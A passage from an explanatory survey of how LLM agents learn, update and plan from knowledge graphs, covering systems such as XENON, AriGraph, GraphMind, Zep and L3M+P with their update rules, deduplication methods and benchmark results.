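2. An LLM reads the records and proposes which items the action needs.
3. The agent tries the action with only those items. If it fails every time, the LLM has to guess again.
4. The agent removes one item at a time and retries. If the action still works, the item was unnecessary and the agent deletes its edge.

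The LLM might propose a log and a crafting table as requirements for planks. The agent can make planks without the table but not without the log, so only the log stays.

Yu and Lu measured the result by structural Hamming distance, which is the number of edges that differ between the learned graph and the true one. ADAM's graph was about 2 edges off, compared with 32 for an empty graph. Much of this accuracy came from studying one action at a time and using the order of events to rule out impossible causes. Without these two simpler methods, ADAM was 19 edges off. Three agents that used them but did no experiments were 4 or 5 edges off.

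The experiments seem to matter more when the agent has to use what it has learned. In a version of Minecraft with altered recipes, only ADAM reached diamonds within the step limit, and the other agents got no further than raw iron, but Yu and Lu ran only three trials per task. In the ordinary game, ADAM needed 68 steps on average to reach diamonds, and Voyager, an earlier agent, needed 75 when Yu and Lu directed it towards diamonds. The two were about equal until ADAM ran several experiments in parallel.

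ADAM also depends on choosing its starting inventory. A simulator allows this, but a player in a normal game can't restart with everything except the crafting table.

XENON, the agent that Lee and colleagues built, starts with nothing and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. A failure is ambiguous because the recipe may be wrong, the agent may have tried to mine something it should have crafted, or STEVE-1 may have failed to carry out a correct instruction. For each item v and action a (mine, craft or smelt), XENON counts successes S and failures F, and it rules out the action when F ≥ S + 2. For an item it has never obtained, two failures rule out an action, so two failures of each action, six in total, rule out all three. XENON concludes that the recipe is wrong only after ruling out all three actions.

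It then takes the three items with the most similar names among those it has already obtained, and combines their ingredients into a new guess. For the iron nugget, these might be the iron ingot, iron pickaxe and iron shovel that Qwen saw. Their combined ingredients include furnace, iron ore, coal, stick, crafting table and iron ingot. The list includes ingredients the nugget doesn't need, but it also contains the ingot that Qwen kept leaving out, so crafting can now succeed. After the first success, XENON replaces the guess with the ingredients that were used up.

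Each further revision raises the quantities, in case they were too low. After more than three revisions, XENON treats the item as one that may not exist and revises every recipe that depended on it to no longer need it. XENON also tries again to obtain the item with eight of every crafting material it knows, in case the item is real.

### What correction gained

Lee and colleagues measured how many of 67 Minecraft items had exactly the right recipe in the agent's graph. XENON started with three plans written by people, which left more than 80% of the recipes to learn. After 400 practice games, it had about 60% of the recipes right when STEVE-1 controlled the player and about 90% when prewritten code did. An agent that asked the LLM to correct itself reached about 40% in both settings, no better than one that never revised its guesses.

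They then used a text version of Minecraft in which every valid action succeeds, so the player's mistakes in carrying out actions no longer affected the results. In one setting they also changed some of the game's recipes so that the model's prior knowledge of them was wrong. The table gives the share of recipes each agent had correct after 3,000 steps. All three agents used XENON's method for choosing actions.

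| Revision of recipes after failures | Original recipes | Changed recipes |
|---|---|---|
| XENON's procedure | 97% | 97% |
| The LLM revises its own guess | 57% | 30% |
| None | 53% | 13% |

XENON also relearned all seven recipes that Lee and colleagues changed halfway through a run, after 1,500 steps. They told the agents which items had changed, but not how. The self-correcting agent relearned 80% of the recipes when only the ingredients had changed, and none when the required action had changed. Knowing which items had changed made this easier than it would be in a world that changes without notice.

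Another test comes close to comparing a frozen graph with a corrected one. Lee and colleagues gave every agent the recipes of ordinary Minecraft, then tested it in a game with altered recipes. XENON obtained far more of the 67 items in a single episode than agents that left the graph uncorrected or relied on the LLM to correct it. An error near the bottom of the technology tree blocks many items, because an agent that can't make a stone pickaxe can't get anything that requires one. The agents also differed in how they remembered successful and failed actions, so not all of the gap is due to the graph. The test changed only the rules of the game, so it doesn't measure how well agents keep track of where things are.

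Better recipes helped the agent complete more tasks. In Minecraft with STEVE-1, an agent using the model's guesses and the three starting plans completed 54% of the wood tasks, 10% of the iron tasks and 26% of the diamond tasks. With the learned graph, it completed 82%, 36% and 59%.

But an agent that received the true graph did better, with a success rate of 79% over all tasks, against 54% for the complete XENON agent with its learned graph. The gap was widest on items that use redstone, a mineral, where the rates were 75% and 0%. XENON had never seen redstone used in a recipe, so it had no similar item to copy from, and STEVE-1 couldn't gather enough materials to fall back on trying everything. It therefore makes sense to start from a recipe file where one exists and let the agent correct it.

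An agent can play badly even with the true graph. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt Optimus-1 with the same small model and gave it the true graph, it completed only 34% of the tasks.

XENON's method also works outside Minecraft. In a text game about cooking, where the agent had to find the right tool and command for each step of a recipe, XENON succeeded every time, while the self-correcting agent succeeded 75% of the time and one without correction 9%. But XENON learns slowly when there are many possible actions. It needed about 1,400 steps to learn the recipes with 3 actions and about 10,000 with 45, because it treats a recipe as possibly wrong only after every action has failed.

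### What makes what, but not where things are

The plan for the stone sword begins with three logs, but the crafting graph can't help the agent find a tree. Li and colleagues made diamonds easier to find, for both the agent and the human players they compared it with, by raising the chance of diamonds at the right depth from less than 0.1% to 20%. Lee and colleagues used the same public code, which places ore near the player, and then repeated the test in the unmodified game. Even a planner that always produced the correct plan completed only 27% of the iron tasks and none of the gold or diamond tasks. A better controller would help, because STEVE-1 is poor at exploring, but the recipes don't include the location of ore.

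*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rules of the world and where things are in separate graphs. Its agent played Mars, a set of altered Crafter worlds in which, for example, cows may shoot arrows. The first graph has edges for what an action requires and consumes, which an LLM infers from the agent's past attempts. The second, a scene graph, records where the agent has seen things, and the agent updates it at every step. The system turns the learned rules into short programs that check a planned action before the agent takes it, and keeps only programs that correct a wrong prediction by the LLM.

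The agent's average reward over eight worlds was 6.7, compared with 5.5 for the best earlier LLM method and 7.9 for DreamerV3, which had trained for a million steps in each world. Removing both graphs lowered the reward by about 24%. Zhou and colleagues didn't remove them one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. In the world that changed the terrain, dangers and recipes all at once, the reward was only 1.3. The researchers suggest that their rules capture single changes better than complicated combinations.

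Their formula for the scene graph adds each new observation to the old graph and deletes nothing. Under the formula as written, a cow that has wandered off would stay in the graph at its old place.

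## How does an agent write a graph during play?

To avoid outdated edges like the one for the wandering cow in WALL-E 2.0, an agent has to work out which stored facts a new observation contradicts. AriGraph, a 2024 text-game memory from Anokhin and colleagues, does this after every observation. Its text-game experiments used a version of GPT-4, but *NeSyFS*, from July 2026, still updates its graph in almost the same way.

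### The two layers of AriGraph

Anokhin and colleagues define their graph as G = (V_s, E_s, V_e, E_e), where V_s and E_s make up semantic memory and V_e and E_e make up episodic memory.

- V_s contains the semantic nodes, which are things such as the key and the table.
- E_s contains the semantic edges. Each is a triple (v, rel, u), where v and u are semantic nodes and rel is the relation between them.
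- V_e contains the episodic nodes. There is one for every step t, and it holds the complete text of the observation o_t.
- E_e contains the episodic edges. The one for step t is the pair (o_t, E_s^t), where E_s^t is the set of all triples that the agent extracted from o_t.

An episodic edge records which facts the agent learned at the same moment. It joins an observation to a set of triples, which are themselves edges, whereas an ordinary edge joins two nodes. Anokhin and colleagues admit that "edge" isn't strictly the right word.

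### The update, step by step

After each observation, the agent goes through six steps:

1. An LLM reads the observation o_t and writes down its facts as triples. These are E_s^t, and the things they mention are V_s^t.
2. A program collects every stored edge that touches one of the things in V_s^t. Anokhin and colleagues call this set E_s^rel.
3. The LLM receives both lists and decides which stored triples a new triple replaces. It answers with a list of pairs, each with an old triple and the new one that takes its place.
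4. The program deletes the old triples from the graph.
5. It adds the new things and the new triples.
6. It stores the full text of the observation as an episodic node and links it to all the triples in E_s^t.

For the semantic edges, this comes to

E_s ← (E_s \ E_out) ∪ E_s^t

where E_out, a part of E_s^rel, is the set of triples that the LLM judged outdated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues list updating as a basic memory operation alongside writing, reading and deleting. In AriGraph, an update is simply a deletion followed by a write.

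The second step keeps the comparison short. Even if the graph holds a thousand facts about a mansion, the LLM receives only the few that concern the things in front of the agent. NeSyFS shortens the comparison further by first dropping new triples that are already in the graph.

Much of the graph's quality depends on how the LLM phrases the triples. Anokhin and colleagues limit each triple to seven words and have the LLM split complicated facts, so that "John is an engineer at Google" becomes one triple for the job and another for the employer. If the text only suggests something, the LLM must express the doubt in the relation, as in (John, could be, winner), which is a makeshift way to store a guess in plain triples. When the agent takes an object, the triple must take the form (item, is in, inventory). The LLM must not record the agent's own location, presumably because it would become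 outdated with every move and the current observation already contains it.

### The key changes place

In the house with the locked cellar, the agent has read the notice in the hall and stored four triples. It enters the kitchen and takes the key.

| | Entering the kitchen | Taking the key |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | An iron key lies on a table in the kitchen | The agent picks up the iron key from the table |
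| New triples | (table, is in, kitchen), (key, is on, table) | (key, is in, inventory) |
| Stored triples that touch them | (kitchen, is next to, hall), (key, opens, cellar) | (key, opens, cellar), (key, is on, table) |
| Deleted | None | (key, is on, table) |

At the second step, the LLM has to recognize that a key in the inventory can't also be on the table but can still open the cellar. The prompt includes examples of outdated facts and of facts that still hold. In one, the agent picks up a broom, and the new triple replaces two old ones, that the kitchen contains the broom and that the broom is on the floor. The LLM has to replace both, or the graph will have the broom in two places. In another example, the triple saying that a brush is for painting stays in the graph when a new triple places the brush in the art class, because the two triples concern different properties.

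Anokhin and colleagues instruct the LLM several times in the prompt to keep the old triple when it is unsure. The graph will therefore tend to contain a few outdated edges, which they prefer to losing something important.

The pairs in step 3 create another weakness, which is that the procedure handles changes the agent sees happening much better than changes it has to infer from an absence. Suppose the agent had left the key on the table and gone back to the hall, and someone else had then taken the key. When the agent returns to the kitchen, it sees a bare table. No new triple mentions the key, so there is nothing to pair with (key, is on, table), and the old triple stays. It would be removed only if the LLM happened to write something like (table, is, empty) and then recognised the conflict.

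### What the observation still holds

Deleting (key, is on, table) changes only the semantic layer. The episodic node from the kitchen keeps its full text, and the agent can still reach it because the episodic edge links it to (table, is in, kitchen), which remains in the graph.

If someone asks where the agent found the key, the answer is in memory as text that the LLM has to read. The graph doesn't mark that sentence as out of date or record that one triple replaced another. In the code that Anokhin and colleagues published, the triples that the agent looks up also have no step number or link back to their source.

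### Which room is this?

In these text games, the observation gives the name of the room, so the AriGraph code builds the map with a fixed rule rather than the LLM. If the agent goes east from the hall and the location changes to the kitchen, the rule adds an edge between the two rooms.

Mapping is much harder when places have no names. In *GraphMind*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) built an agent for BabyAI, a simulated grid world of square rooms connected by coloured doors. The agent's tasks include fetching a key for a locked door and putting a grey ball next to a green key. It sees at most a seven-by-seven area of squares, extending from its own position in the direction it faces. Shin and colleagues made the game harder by making open doors block the view as well.

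Their graph has four types of relation:

| Relation | What it records |
|---|---|
| is_connected_with | Which rooms are joined by a door |
| contains | Which objects and doors are in a room |
| is_located_to | In which direction an object lies |
| are_apart | How far two objects are from each other |

The graph needs to record directions and distances because the game has many identical objects. If a room has two green doors, this information lets the agent tell the one to the north from the one next to the ball.

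Four modules, each a separate prompt to the LLM, build the graph:

1. *Verify node transition.* The LLM reads the recent views and actions and decides whether the agent has gone through a door, and if so, which one and in what direction.
2. *Extract information.* It lists the objects in the current view, with their directions and distances.
3. *Determine the current node.* It receives the room where the agent was before, the rooms next to that one with their contents, and the current view. It then answers with the number of a known room or decides that the room is new.
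4. *Update entity information.* It merges the view with the stored record of the room. A single view often shows only part of a room, so the record fills up over several steps. The prompt also includes any changes to doors and to what the agent is carrying, which the LLM needs if the agent has just picked up the ball.

The hard part is recognising a room the agent has already visited. The agent's view changes when it turns around without moving, and a room looks different when the agent comes back through another door and sees it from the opposite side. Two different rooms can also look the same. The LLM therefore can't rely on changes in the view and has to work out where the agent is from its sequence of turns and steps.

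Shin and colleagues show a case where this went wrong. The agent had only turned and walked within one room. Because the view had changed a great deal, the LLM inferred that the agent must have gone through a door "implicitly" and added a fourth room to a graph that needed three. The same room then appears twice in the graph, with some of its objects in each copy. Later views may be added to either copy, so the error is more serious than overlooking a ball.

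For this reason, Shin and colleagues run the first module five times and take the majority answer. If each run had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But all five runs use the same views, so a misleading change of view is likely to cause errors in several of them at once. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the five runs also take about 18,800 input tokens (about 3,800 each) to answer a yes-or-no question, while everything else the agent does at a decision step takes about 7,000.

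Shin and colleagues decided against coordinates, an obvious alternative, because an LLM that has to keep track of its position will make small mistakes that add up. That is a good reason not to give the job to an LLM, but in a world this simple an ordinary program could count the turns and steps without error. A robot whose wheels slip can't count them so reliably, and roboticists have long worked on the same problem of recognizing a place already visited, which they call loop closure. Shin and colleagues suggest comparing the current view with stored views of known rooms before adding a new one. They also expect more trouble in worlds like Minecraft, where an open landscape doesn't divide into rooms.

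### Two names for one thing

Recognising a room is an extreme case of a problem that every growing graph has, which is deciding whether two entries refer to the same real-world thing. Bian (2025), in *LLM-Empowered Knowledge Graph Construction*, calls this task entity alignment. Researchers first needed it to combine separate databases, but an agent needs it constantly because an LLM may call the same object "key" at one step and "iron key" at the next.

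AriGraph has no separate step for matching different names for the same thing. It treats two nodes as the same only if they have the same name, and Anokhin and colleagues mention that a graph can end up with unconnected nodes for "grill" and "grilling". Their search partly makes up for this by also looking for names with similar meanings, but the update, as they describe it, does not. Suppose the graph contains (key, is on, table) and the LLM writes (iron key, is in, inventory) about the same key. The program looks for stored edges that touch "iron key" and finds none, so the LLM never compares the two triples, and the graph then has the key in two places. The extraction prompt includes examples of earlier triples, which should encourage the LLM to reuse names.

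Memory systems for assistants that talk to people need to detect duplicates more thoroughly, since people refer to the same thing in many ways. One example is Zep, a commercial service whose graph is built by the Graphiti library. The paper *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes its original method. For each new thing, the system runs a similarity search over the names of stored things and a keyword search over their names and summaries. An LLM then receives these candidates and the conversation, decides whether the new thing is a duplicate, and if so chooses the fullest name for the merged node.

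This took an LLM call for every thing and every fact, which became expensive and gave inconsistent results. According to Zep's *Graphiti Hits 20K Stars! + MCP Server 1.0*, a company post from November 2025, fixed rules now come first:

1. If two names are identical apart from capitals and extra spaces, the program merges them.
2. If a name is short or repetitive, such as a four-letter first name, comparing letters isn't reliable, and the question goes straight to the LLM.
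3. For other names, the program cuts each one into overlapping fragments of three characters. It divides the number of fragments that two names share by the number of different fragments in both, and merges the two if the result is above 0.9.
4. Only the remaining cases go to the LLM.

The threshold is strict enough that even a plural goes to the LLM. "Iron key" and "iron keys" share six of seven fragments, counting the space as a character, which gives a score of about 0.86. Questions that depend on meaning, such as whether "the cellar key" is the iron one, also go to the LLM.

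Other recent systems identify duplicate nodes without using the LLM. In *Selective Forgetting* (2026), the program treats a new node as a duplicate if its type and title match those of a stored node. Otherwise it compares the numerical representations of the two nodes and merges them if their similarity is above 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. In *H-Mem* (2026), the program first looks for an identical name with a compatible type, then for names that share words or have similar spelling. If it merges two nodes, it keeps the second name as an alias and links the merged node to every piece of text that mentions it.

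None of these tests can prove that two things are the same. *Entity resolution and deduplication*, a guide from the graph database company Neo4j, points out that two competing products can have very similar representations. It adds that checking types helps to separate Apple the company from the fruit, but not two people with the same name.

A wrong merge is usually harder to repair than a missed one. If the program merges the iron key with a silver key that opens the garden gate, the graph now shows one key that opens both doors, and separating the two keys requires knowing which fact came from which observation. H-Mem's links to the source text would help with this. After a missed merge, both nodes are still there and a later clean-up can join them. Cognee, another memory library, has a clean-up that combines nodes like "New York City" and "NYC". Because it deletes the duplicates, the developers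 advise users to do a trial run and make a backup first.

### Delete the old fact, or date it?

After merging settles which thing a new fact is about, the system must decide what to do with any old fact that conflicts with it. In *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of conflict. The world may have changed, as when the key moves from the table to the inventory. The old fact may have been wrong from the start, perhaps because the agent misread the notice. Or both facts may be true in different circumstances, for example if the cellar is locked at night and open during the day. They warn against treating all three alike by always keeping only the newest fact.

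AriGraph deletes the old triple in the first two situations, so the graph no longer shows which one occurred. Nguyen and colleagues describe two alternatives, marking the old fact as inactive or keeping each version with its dates. The graph version of Mem0, another memory system, takes the first approach. According to *GASim* (2026), an LLM looks for conflicts and marks outdated relations as invalid without deleting them.

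Zep does the latter. It stores every message as an episode, much like AriGraph's episodic nodes, and extracts facts from it. Each fact has four timestamps. Two record when the fact became true in the world (t_valid) and when it stopped being true (t_invalid). The other two record when the system stored the fact (t′_created) and when it marked it as expired (t′_expired).

Suppose a household assistant is told at 09:00 that the cellar key is on the kitchen table. At 14:00, someone tells it that they put the key in the drawer an hour ago. The system uses the message's timestamp to convert "an hour ago" to 13:00. An LLM compares the new fact with related stored ones and finds the contradiction. The system then records that the old fact stopped being true at 13:00, when the new one began.

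| Fact | True from | True until | Stored | Expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is on the table | 09:00 | 13:00 | 09:00 | 14:00 |
| The key is in the drawer | 13:00 | | 14:00 | |

From this record, a program can work out that at 13:30 the key was in the drawer but the system still listed it as on the table. That would explain why a robot went to the wrong place then. After the deletion, a program can't recover either fact from AriGraph's triples.

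The dates depend on how well the LLM interprets the conversation. If a message says that the key is on the table, the fact begins at the time of the message, although the key may have been there for days. Corrections are a bigger problem. Suppose someone says at 15:00 that the iron key opens the attic, not the cellar. The new fact would begin at 15:00, so by Zep's rule the old one would end then, and the graph would wrongly show that the key had opened the cellar until that afternoon. Rasmussen and colleagues state that their system always gives priority to new information, the policy that Nguyen and colleagues warn against. Each fact keeps a link to the message it came from, so someone can check it, but the link doesn't guarantee that the fact is correct, according to Zep's current documentation, *Context Graph overview*.

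Keeping history also makes the graph larger. If the key moves twenty times, a graph with dates has 21 facts about its location, and only one is current. A search for the key must filter out the old facts or leave the model to sort them by date. Zep gives the model each fact with its dates, but *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it searches. Both can be true, because a search can select facts by their wording and add the dates afterwards.

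The model must be able to use the dates, as Rasmussen and colleagues' own test shows. They asked questions about long conversations and compared Zep with giving the model the entire conversation. On questions about facts that had changed, GPT-4o improved from 78.2% to 83.3% with Zep, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini fell from 76.9% to 74.4%. On questions that involved reasoning about time, both improved, GPT-4o from 45.1% to 62.4%. Newer models would probably handle the dates better. The test didn't include a version of Zep that deleted old facts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping them.

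Whether an agent should keep old facts depends on its task. To tidy a house, it needs to know where things are now, and a graph without old facts is smaller and easier to search. An assistant that may have to explain what it did yesterday needs the old facts and their order. History can also help an agent find a missing object, because a key that has returned to the drawer ten times is probably there again. With AriGraph, the agent would have to gather this history from ten separate observations.

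Facts would be easy to date in a game. The agent knows at which step it saw something, so a program could stamp each triple with the current step number when adding it, and stamp it again instead of deleting it. The LLM would have no extra work, because it would not have to extract any dates.

### Who decides, the model or fixed code?

In most of these systems, the LLM selects what to change and ordinary code makes the change. In AriGraph, the LLM names the outdated triples and a program deletes them. In Zep, the LLM identifies duplicates and contradictory facts, and prewritten database queries store the results. Rasmussen and colleagues chose prewritten queries over LLM-written ones to keep the data format consistent and reduce the chance of hallucination. L3M+P also has a program check each update against a list of permitted facts.

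The systems differ more in which choices they leave to the LLM. According to GASim, the basic version of Mem0 retrieves stored facts similar to the new one, and the LLM chooses whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. In *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026), the LLM can add, modify or skip. It may modify a stored entry only to add detail or make a minor correction, not to record a change in the world, so if the key moved, it would have to add a new entry beside the old one. It should also add when in doubt, because a wrong merge can permanently destroy information. Anokhin and colleagues similarly told their LLM to keep an old triple when unsure.

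Fixed code can have a large influence even when the LLM makes the final decision. *PlugMem* (2026) has an LLM combine similar pieces of knowledge into one and decide whether to deactivate the originals, which stay in storage. But a program first selects the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 cut the number of entries that led to a merge from 477 to 171, out of 3,413, with no change to the LLM or its instructions.

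An agent can also store everything and decide which facts are current only when it needs them, as *DISCERN* (2026) proposes. To answer a question, an LLM chooses from a set of fixed search tools, one of which goes through the successive versions of a fact and separates the current one from those it has replaced. These tools make no LLM calls and can't change the graph, so a wrong answer doesn't damage the memory. However, they rely on facts and links that an LLM extracted earlier, and the agent has to repeat this sorting for every question.

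## How does an agent get from the graph to a plan?

An agent with a correct graph can still plan badly if the facts it needs don't reach the part of the system that makes the plan. In AriGraph, a language model makes the plan, so a retrieval step selects a few triples and past observations to put in its prompt. Other agents pass the facts to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current state to the goal.

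### AriGraph's two searches

Anokhin and colleagues search the triples first. They use a similarity search in which Contriever, a small pre-trained model, supplies the lists of numbers. A program multiplies the query's list with each triple's, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A width w and a depth d limit the search:

1. The program puts the query in a queue with distance 0.
2. It takes the first entry out of the queue and skips it if its distance is already d.
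3. Otherwise it adds the w best-scoring triples to the results.
4. It puts the things at both ends of these triples in the queue as new queries, with a distance one higher.
5. It goes back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

With the six triples of the house, w = 2, d = 2 and the query "get into the cellar", the first lookup might return (key, opens, cellar) and (cellar, is below, hall). The next queries are "key", "cellar" and "hall". The lookup for the key adds (key, is on, table), and the lookup for the hall adds (kitchen, is next to, hall). The lookup for the cellar can return only two of the three triples about it, so it may leave out that the cellar is locked. The table and the kitchen are at distance 2, so the search ends there, again without finding which room the table is in.

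Higher settings would fix this but quickly make the results longer. With w = 3, two rounds return at most 3 + 18 = 21 triples and three rounds at most 129, though many lookups return the same triples again. *PersonalAI* (2025), which builds on AriGraph and lets developers swap its search method, found that the best configuration depended on the benchmark and the size of the model.

Some newer systems therefore let the model choose how to search. Polonuer, Vittor and colleagues, in *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval*, let an LLM decide when to search the whole graph and when to follow relations more deeply. In *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026), the model moves through the graph with a set of tools and judges after each step whether to continue, change direction or stop. This takes more model calls than a fixed search, but the model can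 keep looking if it finds the table but not the room it is in.

AriGraph's second search ranks the stored observations. It uses the triples that the first search returned:

score = (n / N) · log₂ N

N is the number of triples that the agent extracted from the observation, and n is how many of them the first search returned.

| Triples from the observation (N) | Returned by the search (n) | Score |
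|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3/8 × 3 = 1.125 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/4 × 2 = 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/1 × 0 = 0 |

Anokhin and colleagues give the observation with a single triple a score of zero because its text is unlikely to add anything to the triple. It would rank first if only the share of matching triples counted. The logarithm in the score favours observations that yielded many facts, and the k highest-scoring observations go into the prompt in full.

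In the house, the agent extracted four triples from the hall, and the search above returned three of them, so the hall scores 3/4 × 2 = 1.5. The agent extracted two triples from the kitchen, and the search returned one, so the kitchen scores 0.5. With k = 1, the agent gets only the text about the hall, although the table's location is in the text about the kitchen.

Deleting triples may also affect this ranking. Once (key, is on, table) is deleted, only one triple from the kitchen's observation remains. It is unclear from the formula whether N still counts the deleted triple. If N excludes it, the kitchen's score is always 0, and the text recording where the key used to be becomes very hard to find.

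The results of both searches go into the agent's working memory. The LLM uses this memory to write a plan, which lists sub-goals and a reason for each. The LLM must keep a sub-goal until the agent achieves it or no longer needs it, whereas SPRING made a new plan at every step. Given a second prompt, the LLM then chooses one action from the game's list of valid actions.

### Routes and unexplored exits

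A short program can use the graph to work out which exits the agent has never used. A text search can find notes that mention an exit, but it can't return the unused exits because no single note lists them.

In AriGraph, the LLM writes triples for exits, such as (kitchen, has exit, south), and for the positions of rooms, such as (hall, east of, kitchen). For each room, the program lists the exits and removes those that lead to a room the agent already knows. If the kitchen has exits to the south and east, and the hall lies to the east, only the southern exit remains. Before planning, an LLM checks whether the current plan involves finding something and answers true or false. The agent receives the list of exits only if the answer is true.

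Without this exploration help, AriGraph's score fell from the maximum of 1.0 to 0.87 in both a treasure hunt and a cooking game, and from 0.79 to 0.76 in a game about tidying a house. Each score is the average of the best three of five runs, so the smaller difference means little.

AriGraph also adds commands such as "go to kitchen" to the agent's choices, and a program uses the map to find the route. The LLM can then choose a destination several rooms away without working out each step.

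GraphMind, the agent that Shin and colleagues built for a grid world of rooms and coloured doors, gives the LLM three tools for reading its graph:

| Tool | What the LLM supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Get neighbor entity information | A room | Everything stored about that room and the rooms next to it, with a count of visits during the current decision |
| Search closest entity | A room and an object | The rooms on the way to the nearest known example of the object, or a message that the agent hasn't found one |
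| Find unexplored closed door | A room | The rooms on the way to the nearest closed or locked door, or a message that the graph contains none |

The tools for objects and doors use breadth-first search, which checks the starting room, then every room one door away, then every room two doors away, and so on. The first match is the nearest one, counted in doors. The neighbour tool only reads out part of the graph. From the messages about missing objects, the LLM can tell that it has to explore before it can finish the plan.

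With these tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro writes a plan as instructions. In one example, the agent had to put a yellow ball next to a red key. The model wrote 15 instructions at once, telling the agent to put down the grey ball it was holding, go through the grey door, fetch the yellow key, come back, open the locked yellow door, pick up the yellow ball, return, and drop it next to the red key. The actor, a separate program, carries out each instruction. The LLM then checks whether the instruction worked and revises the plan if necessary.

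*GraphWalk* (2026) instead deliberately leaves the search for a path to the model. In its maze test, one tool lists the open squares next to a given square, and another checks whether the squares visited so far form a connected path. The model has to decide when to turn back. This is a good way to test whether a model can find its way through a graph, but an agent with a task to complete might as well use breadth-first search, which takes almost no time and makes no mistakes on a correct map.

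All these tools contain knowledge that a person wrote. AriGraph's exit finder needs to know which relations stand for exits and which nodes are places. Shin and colleagues criticise it for this and for relying on the game to list the valid actions. But their own door tool depends on someone having known that unexplored space in this game lies behind closed doors. They also wrote the six instructions that make up the plans, such as "pass through door x", and the actor is a program with hand-coded rules. When an LLM replaced that program, success in the nine-room layouts fell from 66.7% to 20.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model often interpreted the plan correctly but moved the agent wrongly, for example bringing two objects closer together but not side by side.

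### Looking up facts or reading the whole graph

Shin and colleagues also tested whether the tools were better than full-graph prompting, which they call static memory. The agent still updated its graph during play, so "static" refers only to how the model read it. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash on a task of putting one object next to another.

| Rooms | Lookup with tools | Whole graph in the prompt |
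|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% ± 3.3 | 93.3% ± 4.8 |
| 9 | 66.7% ± 8.6 | 58.6% ± 9.0 |

The numbers after the ± are standard errors. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points for four rooms and 12 for nine, so chance could easily produce both gaps. With 30 runs per cell, the four-room gap is a single run. Each agent also built its own graph, and in the small layouts the agent with full-graph prompting happened to build the more accurate one. The experiment therefore can't show that lookup is better. Lookup also used slightly more tokens in total, because even a nine-room graph is short.

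Looking up only the matching part of the graph should help more as the graph grows. In a household simulation by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o recorded changes correctly 71.5% of the time when its prompt included the whole graph and 96% when it received only the matching part. A large prompt with many similar pens, lamps and tables gives the model more chances to pick the wrong object. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

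### How L3M+P turns triples into a planning problem

L3M+P, the household system that Agarwal and colleagues tested there, doesn't rely on the LLM to write the plan. Its graph uses the vocabulary of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a planning problem in two files. The domain file lists the types of things, the predicates (the kinds of facts that can hold) and the actions. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

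Every triple in the graph is one predicate with its arguments. The triple (key, is on, table) becomes the PDDL fact (is_on key table). For the house with the locked cellar, the domain file needs three actions:

| Action | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk from x to y | The robot is in x, x and y adjoin, and y is not locked | The robot is in y and no longer in x |
| Take k from t | The robot is in the room with t, and k is on t | The robot holds k, and k is no longer on t |
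| Unlock y with k | The robot is next to y and holds k, and k opens y | y is no longer locked |

From the hall, the robot can't use the cellar door, because it is locked and the robot has no key. The only possible action is to walk to the kitchen. There the robot can take the key or walk back, and taking the key lets it unlock the door once it returns to the hall. The plan has five actions: walk to the kitchen, take the key, walk to the hall, unlock the cellar door, and enter the cellar. Real planners also estimate how far each state is from the goal, since the number of possible states grows very fast with the number of objects.

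When someone gives the robot a task, L3M+P goes through four steps:

1. It looks up the triples that matter for the task.
2. The LLM writes the goal in PDDL.
3. A program copies the triples into the problem file as the starting state.
4. The planner searches for a plan.

The lookup is more elaborate than AriGraph's. The LLM first turns the request into a small graph. For "the key on the kitchen table", this would show a key on a table and the table in a kitchen. A program then tries possible matches between this graph and the stored one and keeps the best overall match. If a house has four tables but only one in the kitchen, this method can find the right table, while a search by name alone could return any of the four.

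The planner treats any fact missing from the problem file as false. If the lookup leaves out (key, is on, table), the planner finds no available key and reports that it can't reach the goal. Agarwal and colleagues found that incomplete lookups caused most of the remaining failures. However, the planner solved small problem files 12.5 times as fast on average as files containing the whole household, even counting lookup time.

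### What L3M+P gained

In the text simulation, people moved things, switched lights on and off and answered phones, and the agent received a sentence about each change. It sometimes had to carry out a task, such as washing dishes or bringing someone a drink. Agarwal and colleagues compared seven versions. In the table, "the check" means testing each update against the domain file.

| Version | Correct updates | Correct plans |
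|---|---|---|
| Complete starting graph, no updates | – | 67.5% |
| LLM updates with the whole graph in the prompt | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| The same, with the check | 71% | 72.5% |
| LLM updates with ordinary lookup | 77.5% | 80% |
| The same, with the check | 92.5% | 85% |
| LLM updates with lookup by matching | 96% | 87.5% |
| The same, with the check (full L3M+P) | 98% | 90% |

The version without updates produced correct plans for two thirds of the tasks, because most things in the house stayed where they were. Careless updates raised that by only five percentage points. The plan figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 tasks, so five points may be only two tasks. Updating the graph helped a lot only when the updates were nearly always right.

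A single wrong deletion from the graph can make a plan fail. In one case, the agent heard that Jessica had turned off the light in the laundry room. The LLM should have deleted the fact that the light was on, but it deleted the fact that the light was in the laundry room. Later someone asked the robot to turn off all lights and taps. The LLM wrote the right goal, but the robot couldn't carry out the plan because it included switching off the laundry light, which was already off. The check against the domain file probably wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the deleted triple was in the correct format.

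A second test took place in a 3D household simulator, with 20 runs for each of five kinds of task. L3M+P got spoken news and a description of what the robot could see, and completed 65% to 90% of the tasks. A version without spoken news completed 0% to 15% of four kinds and 55% of the fifth, putting food in the fridge. That version went to each object's last known place and didn't search further, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, so a robot that looked around would have done better. The test measures how much being told about changes helps, but it doesn't compare a graph with another kind of memory.

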